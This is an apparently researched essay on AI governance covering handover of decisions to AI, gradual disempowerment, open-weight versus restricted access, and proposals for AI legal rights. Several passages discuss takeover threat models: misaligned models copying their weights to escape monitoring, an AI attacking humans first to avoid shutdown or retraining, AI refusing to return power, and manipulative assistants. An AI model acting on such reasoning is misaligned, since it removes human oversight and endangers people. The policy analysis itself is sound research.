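A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let a be the probability that the AI system really is aligned, and let w be how bad life under an aligned AI's rule would be compared with a takeover. Then:

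expected harm of handover = (1 − a) + a × w

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of the AI systems being aligned (a) is 90%, and that there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe as bad as a takeover if people stay in charge. Someone who sees nothing wrong with aligned AI rule sets its harm relative to a takeover (w) to zero. Handover then has an expected harm of 10%, so it looks much better. Someone who sets w at 0.2 gets 28% and would keep people in charge. Alignment research could change the second person's mind, since certainty that the system was aligned would lower the expected harm to 20%. But no amount of alignment research would persuade someone who sets w above 0.25.

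People disagree widely about w. Some who work on existential risk would not count a future as human disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a future, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

### Who decides and who benefits

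Greenblatt separates making decisions from benefiting from them. "Handing off decision making to AIs is fine", he wrote in the exchange about the gradual disempowerment paper. For him, the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. If an AI system is very capable and reliably does what its owner wants, he thinks the owner is better off letting it make all the decisions than asking it for advice.

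Many people already live partly like this. Someone with a pension doesn't choose which shares the fund buys, but still decides how to spend the income in retirement. They can rely on that income because courts would make the fund pay, and the people who run the courts don't work for the fund. If AI systems ran the fund, the courts and the police, AI systems would both keep the record of the pension claim and enforce it. The claim would then be worth something only as long as those systems stayed aligned.

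Davidson describes an extreme case in which competition becomes so fierce that people could wait in a bunker, or as scans of their brains, while AI delegates fought over the economy on their behalf. Afterward, people would control whatever their delegates had won. No human would make an important decision during the contest, and nobody could force a victorious delegate to open the bunker.

Greenblatt's distinction holds if alignment is solved, the case he has in mind, but even then it mainly protects people who own something. A clerk who has lost her job and has no shares neither makes the decisions nor spends the profits. Greenblatt thinks the owners could cheaply support her, but he does not think the typical person should find this reassuring.

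Owners also need to understand what they are choosing between. In Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A shareholder in that position could still spend her dividends on a house, but she would have to trust an AI system to tell her whether the company's plans would leave her grandchildren with any influence.

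### Handing over alignment research

AI companies may soon hand over much of their AI safety research to AI systems, though nobody is about to put an AI in charge of the world. AI systems already do much of the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September and is speeding up development of the next model.

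People may be too slow to check all the work AI systems do. A commenter in rohinmshah's *rohinmshah s shortform*, a discussion thread that touches on Google DeepMind's safety plans, compares training an AI to hiring one person and getting ten thousand copies who think 50 times faster than everyone else. Those copies would do 500,000 days of work every day. If a thousand human researchers could each check a day's work in an hour, they would check 8,000 days of work, or 1.6% of the total, in an eight-hour shift. The researchers would have to rely on other AI systems to check the rest, or to choose which 1.6% to read.

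Kokotajlo and Davidson both hope that large numbers of AI systems doing research will solve alignment, and Greenblatt relies on them too. The careful team in the two-team model is in a huge rush, so a substantial part of its chance of solving alignment comes from deferring to an AI system whose trustworthiness is doubtful. Greenblatt accepts that this system might fail to align its successors, and treats that as a risk the team takes once. His claim that developers face the alignment tax only once therefore depends partly on handing alignment research to AI early.

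Letting AI systems do AI research could greatly reduce the risk of a takeover or cause one. Honest systems might do decades of work in months, but misaligned ones could pass on their goals to the next model. The outcome depends on the first system that people trust with the research, so it makes sense to test that system much more carefully than a coding assistant.

Handing alignment research to AI systems has only a small direct effect on gradual disempowerment, because the leading companies employ only a few thousand researchers. The indirect effects could be larger. If the research succeeded, AI would be trustworthy enough for ministries and companies to adopt it faster. The AI systems doing the research might also settle the political and technical question of whether an "aligned" model should follow its user's request, the law, or what the user would want after thinking it over.

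People could keep that choice while leaving most of the experiments to AI. Some researchers expect to keep more than the choice. One participant in the same thread rejects the idea that only automated alignment research could work for powerful AI. They have most hope for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI.

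### The case against handing over

Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough to govern them. Their satisfaction with its decisions would be weak evidence, because AI systems can change what people want.

Davidson describes how this might happen in his attempt to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. In his scenario, about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell AI, and their products flatter users and subtly manipulate them into spending more time with the AI. People start to excuse AI systems that spend resources on pointless projects of their own, and most prefer assistants that play down the danger. A minority still pays for truthful AI, but its members start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

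If someone proposed a handover in that world, most people might sincerely vote for it. Davidson could reply that these systems are not aligned, so his argument for handover does not apply to them. But the voters would think the systems were aligned, and whether a handover happens depends on that judgment.

An aligned AI system can also prevent people's wishes from changing. In an example from the online discussion of Plan A, a religious believer tells an AI assistant to keep them faithful, and it does so competently. Other believers copy the practice to show their own loyalty. Every assistant has followed its instructions, yet after ten years hardly anyone in the community can change their mind.

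One proposal is for AI to act on what people would want after much more reflection. Critics object that a version of you that had thought for a thousand years might seem alien, and that you have no obligation to adopt its wishes. A more modest proposal is for AI to warn people whenever they would certainly later wish they had been warned. People would still make the decision, though the AI would have to judge what they would later wish.

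People might also be unable to reverse a handover. An AI that runs the police and the power grid controls the means people would use to dismiss it, and people who have not governed for decades may no longer know how. Even an aligned AI might refuse to give power back. In Teslo's reading, Alexander would like to tell a fully aligned, godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If such an AI saw that people would govern badly, it would have no reason to let them govern.

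Under English law, someone who signs a lasting power of attorney can revoke it only while they still have the mental capacity to do so. A society could similarly lose the competence to dismiss an AI government, even if it kept the legal right.

If a mistake would be permanent, waiting for better evidence is valuable. If another year of testing would raise the probability that a system is aligned from 90% to 95%, while a year of human rule carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, humanity should wait. But a company in a race may not have a year. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, and a month of testing at the rate above would raise the probability of alignment by about 0.4 percentage points.

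A careful company could even have a reason not to use the month. If it expects a rival to release a system with only a 60% chance of being aligned, and thinks the first superintelligence will decide the outcome, it may prefer to act early with its own system, which has a 90% chance. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) criticizes a plan of this kind, which Alexander defends as "plan C". Under plan C, a safety-minded company builds very powerful AI as far ahead of its rivals as it can, works on making it safe, and releases it just before the rivals catch up.

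Releasing a superintelligence differs from putting it in charge, but the difference may not last long. Under plan C, the release date depends on rivals' progress, whether or not the safety work is finished. Vitalik argues that the plan amounts to an openly nationalistic race, since both call for the people who think they are the good side to accelerate. An international agreement could remove the pressure to release early, making a handover less likely to end in a takeover. It would not make an aligned AI's rule any better for people who value governing themselves.

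### The public dispute in late 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry largely accepts that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He later published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as his own view rather than OpenAI's.

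Teslo encountered the same resignation after she moved to San Francisco. Someone building AI at a large company told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he thought that nobody could now prevent superintelligence, that there would be no other option once it existed, and that AI rule would be much better than everyone dying.

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the leading companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. This is her personal estimate from conversations, made when she had lived in the city for only three weeks. The estimate also combines people who welcome a handover with people who only expect one. The man she quotes might well support a slowdown if he thought it was possible.

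On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He added that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

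Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. According to Castro, Amodei's examples of such tasks included driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He accepted that companies may need to slow or stop some automation, for example when it threatens severe job losses or when AI helps build the next generation of AI without adequate supervision. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, adds that he thought people might want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they continue to understand and control what matters.

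This distinction separates a formal handover from ordinary automation, but gradual disempowerment can happen through ordinary automation alone. A ministry might let AI draft its rules this year, assess claims next year and handle appeals the year after. Each of these is a particular task, and nobody ever decides to let AI govern. Amodei's remarks about job losses and keeping people involved address this gradual process more than his rejection of AI government does.

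OpenAI's Sam Altman also opposes gradually handing over society's future to AI, calling it a "terrible idea", and Meta's Alexandr Wang has warned against it. Amodei accused unnamed executives of using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while building the same kinds of products. All of these companies sell AI that does people's work, so their statements are weak evidence about how much control people will keep.

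Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh notes, for instance, that co-founder Tom Brown expected a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's disavowal consistent with his other public statements. Both could be partly right, since Amodei may oppose something that some of his colleagues expect.

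In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that no democratic process chose to build AI that could replace human labor. Lovely also points out that Amodei has said joint oversight by democratic governments would be "the work of years", but has written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both are true, companies will make some of the most important decisions before the institutions Amodei wants exist.

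Sincerely rejecting handover does not settle what would happen instead. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen is worse than handover or too unstable to last. He considers OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's proposal to keep aligned AI systems ahead of misaligned ones and use them to help people stay in control. According to Mowshowitz, Barak agrees that the present course will not achieve this, and the proposal would require limiting the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to do.

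A slowdown in AI development can still end with humans handing decisions over to AI systems. Teslo calls *AI 2040*, the Plan A scenario, the most concrete account of such a slowdown. One of its authors wrote in an online discussion that by the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The author hopes that AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, but admits that this may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Someone who supports Plan A because they worry about gradual disempowerment would therefore be helping to bring about a future they might consider a defeat.

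### Designs between refusal and handover

One compromise is reversible delegation. A government could give an AI system authority over, say, hospital budgets for two years, and the authority would then expire unless the legislature renewed it. An aligned system would give the authority back when asked, but a misaligned one might do the same while it was too weak to refuse. A record of smooth returns would therefore be only modest evidence of alignment. To protect against takeover, the government would also have to keep AI systems from gaining the means to resist, such as control of weapons, data centers and the process for replacing officials.

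Reversible delegation does more against gradual disempowerment if people practice taking the authority back. Suppose a legislature lets an AI system set the budgets of public hospitals and can decline to renew the arrangement. If 10% of the experienced budget staff left each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would remain after seven years, and the legislature would probably renew because too few people could do the work. To preserve those skills, the hospitals could return to human budgeting for one month a year. This would cost money and probably produce worse budgets. A public health service could tolerate that, but a company would struggle to keep it up if its rivals didn't do the same.

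AI developers could apply the same idea to alignment research by setting a date on which people must decide again how much to leave to AI. Outsiders would need to know how much developers had already handed over. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, wants the government to receive reports on how far companies have automated AI development. These reports could give early warning of a takeover risk, but they would not cover delegation to AI in banks or courts.

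Another design keeps AI as an adviser and leaves each decision to a person. This prevents the AI from acting alone, but a misaligned adviser could still persuade a minister to make decisions that served its goals. If the same model advised every minister, its mistakes or hidden goals would affect the whole government at once. Ministers could compare advice from different companies' models, although those models might share some faults.

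Greenblatt expects owners and officials to keep their power by asking for such advice, which he thinks will be useful unless the AI intentionally gives bad advice or doesn't try. The objection that waiting for people is too slow is convincing for trading shares or guiding missiles, though much less so for amending a constitution, which takes years anyway. People could therefore keep making the most important decisions longest. But an unemployed worker might get excellent advice about how she was losing influence and still have no way to act on it.

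The third design gives every person an AI delegate that actively represents their political interests. Davidson suggests that this could remove many of the oversight problems in the paper. Few citizens can read a 900-page budget bill, but their delegates could read it overnight, notice that page 612 ended a housing grant, and tell everyone who depended on it. This would make it harder for a state to ignore its citizens because they are busy or confused.

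Aligned delegates could also make a takeover harder if they monitored the systems that ran the government. But delegates that ran on the same model would not be independent of one another. If 50 million voters used delegates that ran on three models, a fault in one model might corrupt the advice given to a third of those voters and the negotiations conducted for them. Limiting what delegates can do, such as letting them propose and warn but not vote, would reduce this danger but make them slower than the AI systems of companies and ministries.

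For gradual disempowerment, how much the delegates can help depends largely on what they have to bargain with. Even a very clever negotiator can offer little on behalf of people whose work nobody needs. Delegates would therefore do the most good while their users still have votes, wages and property, when they could help people secure legal rights and a share in the ownership of AI companies. If they arrived after people had lost that leverage, they might do little more than explain to their users why others could ignore their demands.

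## Restricting or spreading access to powerful AI

AI delegates can help only the people who have them, so it matters who may build, run and modify the most capable models. People worried about takeover usually want to limit this to a few closely watched developers, while people worried about gradual disempowerment or power concentration usually want as many people as possible to have capable AI.

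### How the conflict arises

As an invented example, suppose every developer of very powerful AI has an independent 2% chance of building a misaligned system that takes over. The total risk is then 2% with one developer, about 6% with three, and about 33% with twenty. Racing between developers would raise these figures.

Each additional developer of powerful AI adds another chance for misuse or theft. A thief who copied a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, could run the model without its developer's monitoring. A misaligned model could also escape that monitoring by copying its own weights to an outside computer. So people who fear takeover or misuse tend to favor few developers, tight security around weights, and licenses that a government can withdraw.

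These measures also affect who holds power. In the earlier example, a bank's AI agents stopped lending to people who wanted to start a business. If capable models are cheap and anyone may run them, a loan officer the bank dismissed can open a small lender for those borrowers. If only a few licensed companies may run them, and those companies serve only large banks, she can't compete. On a larger scale, a government that controls the only powerful AI needs its citizens less and can watch them more closely.

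### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a detailed case for spreading AI. They expect large companies to replace people from the bottom up. A company stops hiring junior employees once AI can do the work of one for, say, $10,000 a year, which is at least 80% less than the employee costs. It lays off its remaining juniors in the next downturn. Later systems replace middle managers, then senior staff, and in a few firms the chief executive.

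The "curse" is how this changes the incentives of the powerful. Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, compares companies and governments that get their income from AI with rentier states, which get theirs from a resource such as oil. A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens are healthy and educated, but one that sells oil can collect almost as much when most of its citizens are poor, so it has less reason to pay for schools. If AI produced nearly all income, every government would be in the same position as the one that sells oil.

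Most published research on the political effects of resource wealth finds a resource curse, but some credible studies find no effect, or find one only in certain periods and countries. Norway, for example, had a strong democracy before it found oil and still has one, which is a reason to strengthen institutions before AI income arrives. AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because an oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks, and a state with powerful AI might not.

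In a comment on a post by Greenblatt, Laine treats the intelligence curse as narrower than gradual disempowerment. The intelligence curse covers the effects of economic, political and military incentives, while gradual disempowerment also includes subtler cultural changes.

Drago and Laine propose to avert AI catastrophes, spread AI that makes people more productive, and democratize institutions. They want developers to build tools for people instead of replacements as long as people can still add something to AI's work. Examples include better interfaces and models that a small firm can easily train on its own local knowledge. Later, when few people can compete with AI, each person would have AI systems that are closely aligned to them and earn income for them. To democratize institutions, Drago and Laine would reform campaign finance, speed up courts and legislatures, and give citizens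 AI tools for tracking what their governments do.

They also want AI to be cheap. If a system that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company can save money by replacing an employee with it, but most individuals can't afford one. Publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it, known as open weights, would lower that price.

But cheap AI also replaces workers who would have kept their jobs if AI were expensive. A system that costs $20,000 a year would not replace a clerk who earns $15,000, but the same system at $2,000 would. Open weights could therefore spread AI's power among more people while also speeding up gradual disempowerment.

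### Making diffusion safe

Drago and Laine accept that spreading powerful AI gives terrorists and misaligned systems more opportunities to do harm, but they reject locking it down because whoever controlled it would also control most production. They compare promises to share power later with the Leninist theory that a temporary dictatorship would lead to the withering away of the state. They also expect that an AI catastrophe would make a lockdown politically irresistible, so preventing such a catastrophe would save lives and help keep AI widely available.

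Their alternative is to make the world harder to attack:

- Against engineered pandemics, companies that make DNA to order would check their customers and screen each order. Cities would monitor wastewater for new pathogens, and building owners would install ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems.
- Against cyberattacks, programmers would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software and to prove mathematically that critical programs work as intended.
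- Against misaligned AI, developers would combine alignment research with AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a system is misaligned.

They don't expect any single layer to be enough, and they want governments to fund the work the way the US funded Operation Warp Speed, its program to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines.

The main difficulty is timing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found two leading open models to be 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defences such as refitting hospitals' ventilation or rewriting a power company's software would probably take years.

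Software can be vulnerable even when its makers update it promptly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Hardening probably protects less against takeover than against misuse, because a misaligned superintelligence could find an attack that nobody had prepared for. Drago and Laine also argue that a rogue AI would struggle to take over a world where everyone else had capable AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast. This is plausible, but in the example with twenty developers, the others would have to stop about 95% of takeover attempts to bring the risk down to the 2% that a single developer creates.

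### AI that complements people

Drago and Laine's short-term plan depends on a period in which people working with AI outperform AI alone. In April 2025 they expected that period to last at least a few years. METR's data then showed the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every seven months, and from this they estimated that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same number of doublings would take a little over three and a half years. Vaccaro and colleagues' results on people working with AI are also discouraging for the plan.

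Raymond Douglas also wants more AI that complements people. Douglas's *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025) proposes benchmarks that reward models for working well with a person. Developers have little reason to create such benchmarks themselves, because tests with real users are expensive and it is hard to train a model to ask questions at the right moments.

In the comments, Greenblatt asked why this would help, since full automation would presumably still arrive soon. At best, it would arrive slightly later, or people would be more productive for a short time beforehand.

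Douglas agreed that full automation would probably come eventually. But he thought the period when people and AI are strongest together was crucial for doing useful things, so it was worth trying to make it start earlier and last longer. He also suspected that companies build fully autonomous agents because they are an easy and natural target, so better ideas for other products might draw some investment away. He thought that more experience of people and AI cooperating well might also help developers build friendlier systems later.

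Greenblatt doubted that the delay could be more than minor, because the best way to make AI more useful to people is usually to make it more capable in general, and useful products attract more investment in AI. Another commenter added that most of AI's economic value comes from replacing the worker entirely, since a system that does 90% of a job still needs someone for the rest. Douglas conceded that making people more productive with AI worsens the problem in some ways, but guessed that any solution would require it.

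Laine sees more room to change direction. He estimates that the race toward autonomous general AI is about 50% a product of culture and earlier choices. He also thinks computer interfaces would be much worse if Steve Jobs had never lived. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger for ordinary office work, where companies can save a whole salary by removing the person. Complementary AI could still be worth building if people use the extra time it provides to win legal rights or buy a stake in AI companies.

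### Mandatory interoperability

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse”*, published in May 2025, Greenblatt argues that spreading AI through the economy is a poor use of effort because companies already have huge incentives to do it. Drago and Laine praise the coding tool Cursor for keeping a person in charge, but Greenblatt doesn't think it helps with the intelligence curse at all. He also thinks forcing companies to publish the weights of highly capable models would be very dangerous because of misalignment, bioweapons and the speed of progress that might follow.

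His first choice is mandatory interoperability, which would give outsiders deep access to a model without giving them its weights. An outside firm would send training data and instructions through an interface, and the developer's computers would use them to adjust the model's parameters. The firm could also attach probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. Inspectors would check that the developer had not tampered with the service. In a more robust version, the developer would deposit its weights with several secure third parties, which would run the interface.

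Outside firms could then compete to offer the version that serves users best. A tenants' association might pay one firm to align a leading model with tenants' interests, and another to check it for hidden loyalty to the developer. Greenblatt compares the arrangement to rules that separate telecoms networks from the services that run on them, and to Chromium, the code shared by several competing web browsers. He thinks developers could make about as much money as before. But they would have to sell access without terms of service that gave them substantial control over customers, or at least follow a transparent process for banning users.

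The security risks would be smaller than with open weights, but still considerable. AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Users who could deeply retrain a model through an interface could probably do the same, so safety would depend on filters and monitoring outside the model. Greenblatt accepts that these safeguards are necessary against bioweapons and similar threats, and wants to keep their restrictions narrow.

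Depositing the weights elsewhere also gives thieves more targets. If each of six sites had a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 11%. Rivals might also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to do this by sending Claude large numbers of requests. Its responses included preventing users from modifying the conversation history. Mandatory interoperability would require Anthropic to open its models much further.

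Spreading access could raise or lower the risk of takeover. Each retrained version might be misaligned in a way its developer never tested for. But many more researchers could try alignment methods on the best models, and one of them might find a better method.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that closed AI concentrates power because developers profit from it and privately use better models, and that access to retraining solves neither problem. Another commenter replied that competition among outside firms might lower prices. Greenblatt separately suggests releasing models more often, which would narrow the gap between the models developers use and those available to everyone else.

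### When the government has the stronger AI

Mandatory interoperability is meant to work with aligned AI representatives for individual people. But a commenter expected that if a citizen's representative were as capable as GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of the stronger o4, the government would persuade the representative of whatever it wanted.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, develops this objection. A large company can already hire better lawyers than its customers can, but those lawyers are human, and a clever customer sometimes outwits them. With AI representatives, whoever pays for more computation can have a much more capable one. Companies also lose information today because they have to divide their thinking among many employees. A company's copies of one AI could share everything they knew, while citizens'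 representatives would each pursue different goals.

If ten million citizens each spend $10 a month on an AI representative, their combined $100 million could easily exceed what a ministry spends on its own AI. But the ministry can direct its whole budget at one dispute, while each citizen has only $10 worth of reasoning. Citizens would do better if they pooled their money in unions or consumer groups. Even then, a government could withhold the best models from them. Duvenaud thinks governments are unlikely to let civilians have AI powerful enough to organize an effective protest.

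A government might also require every representative to obey its laws first, and then rewrite the laws. One reply is that the people in power are rivals, so some would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it. That is reasonable in a country with competitive elections, but much less so under one-party rule. Kulveit thinks representatives would help at the margin, but that people also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens.

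### How far behind open models are

Citizens who had to rely on open models would probably be months behind users of closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these comparisons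 use publicly available closed models, and developers may have stronger ones they haven't released.

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the difference in ability can grow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla supports open source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. At METR's latest doubling time for task length, the same lag would raise that ratio to 2.3. If AI research sped up until task length doubled every month, the ratio would be 21. So citizens who stayed 4.4 months behind the government could still become much weaker relative to it.

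Low prices make up for some of this. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI spent an average of $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with an open model could therefore try many more approaches for the same money, although extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can't solve.

### Four arrangements compared

The judgments in this table assume that the most capable models fall under the arrangement in question.

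| Arrangement | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central project | Less racing and tighter security, but no rival to stop a failure | Could slow adoption, but makes citizens less necessary to the state | Highest risk |
| A few licensed firms | Fairly low risk if inspections work, though firms still race | Little protection, because firms profit from replacing people | High risk, with some checks between firms |
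| Many firms with shared access | More versions to test, but developers can monitor and withdraw them | Some protection if representatives arrive early and are strong enough | Lower risk, though developers keep their profits and private models |
| Open weights | Highest risk, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model | Mixed, because people gain tools but employers replace them more cheaply | Lowest risk, though owners of many chips keep an advantage |

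In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people in all domains. Douglas guesses that a single nationalized lab would lower the risks of misalignment and misuse. He also thinks it might make a coup more likely, leave society less prepared for dangerous AI, and weaken citizens relative to the state even without a coup.

The United States moved partway toward licensing in 2026. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes the government deciding which companies and agencies could use new models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. In August the administration set out a voluntary testing program that exempts open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett,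 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The program covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026).

The exemption makes some sense while open models are less capable. But nobody can recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they will soon have the abilities that now lead the government to test closed ones.

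Which arrangement is best depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI can make itself far more capable within weeks, a three-month-old model gives citizens little protection, while each additional developer still adds another chance of takeover. Having only a few developers would then be safer, despite the danger of concentrated power. Shared access looks much better if progress takes years, because people have time to use it to build companies, monitor governments and repair vulnerable systems. Plan A tries to create this second situation by slowing progress while dozens of companies catch up.

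A government could also combine arrangements by requiring shared access to the newest models, but allowing developers to publish weights only after outsiders had tested the models and defenders had had enough time to fix the weaknesses they found. This would give people useful AI without making every new capability impossible to withdraw, but it would work only if foreign developers followed similar rules. The leading open models are Chinese, so a US rule on its own would currently keep most new capabilities scarce for only a few months. A longer restriction would need China's agreement, and the two governments negotiating it would be those whose companies already had the most powerful AI.

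## Giving AI systems property and legal rights

Wider access to AI changes which people hold power, but the AI systems still own nothing. A developer may copy, retrain or delete its models as it likes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that sufficiently capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies can. They intend these rights to make takeover less likely, but AI systems that can own property can also accumulate it, which could speed up gradual disempowerment.

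### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider a misaligned AI system that might win a fight with humans but could also lose. Its developer wants to shut it down or retrain it, since it uses expensive computing power for goals that nobody wanted. The AI system can predict this, so it has a reason to disable humans first. Legal penalties would hardly deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

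They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack or leave the other alone. An attack aims to disempower the other side permanently, so it ends the game. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| What happens | Without rights | With rights and long-run trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only the AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
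| Only humans attack | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans leave the AI system alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

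A right not to be deleted seems like a simpler remedy, and it sometimes works in the model. If the right guarantees the AI system 1,500 while its owners put it to work and keep 3,500, the AI system prefers working to fighting, and the owners prefer using it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI system would need more than 1,000 to obey and the owners more than 3,000 to agree, so no division would satisfy both. A promise not to delete the system is also hard to believe, because its owners lose whatever the system gains from it.

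### How trade could keep the peace

A contract not to fight could not be enforced, because the winner of the fight would control the courts. But courts can enforce small agreements. Suppose a company offers an AI system computing time in return for a vaccine design. Without an enforceable contract, the company does best by taking the design and withholding the computing time, which gives the company a payoff of 5 and the AI system 0. The AI system expects this and delivers nothing, so each side gets 1. If the AI system can sue, the company gets only 2 by breaking the agreement, while honoring it gives each side 3, so both sides honor it.

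One such deal is worth far less than a successful attack, but an attack prevents all future deals. A side that earns 3 per round from trading has 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than it would have gained by attacking.

Peace is possible but not certain in this game, since attacking is still the best response to an expected attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to the AI system, it should trade only if it estimates the chance of a human attack at below 50%. If trade is worth 5,100, the chance has to be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, while AI is still weak, as a sacrifice that would signal their intent to cooperate.

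The trading also has to last. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which would make later rounds count for less, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But suppose each round has a 0.1% chance of being the last. The AI system can expect about 1,000 rounds, worth 3,000 in total, and it does better by attacking. For trading to be the better choice with these payoffs, the chance has to stay below 0.06% per round. At one deal a day, that is roughly a 20% chance each year that trade will end.

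Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. In one randomized experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is weak evidence about AI systems, because they, unlike Israelis and Palestinians, might be able to copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years.

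### People have to remain worth trading with

Humans also need something to sell. They could sell land and other resources only once. After that, their labor would have to be worth something to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think it could be, even if AI were better at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI system that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

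This works only if people can live without whatever the AI system is short of. People don't need advanced chips to survive, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Gradual disempowerment would therefore weaken the protection that AI rights offer against takeover. The fewer jobs people can usefully do, the less an AI system loses by ending trade with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems from improving at certain tasks that people still do best. This would help with both risks, but AI would produce less than it could. The ban would also have to cover developers, since they could otherwise train a successor to do the same tasks.

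### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Developers could try a much smaller version of this trade without giving AI systems general rights. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the basic reasoning, which is that an AI system with no cooperative options can only act uncooperatively.

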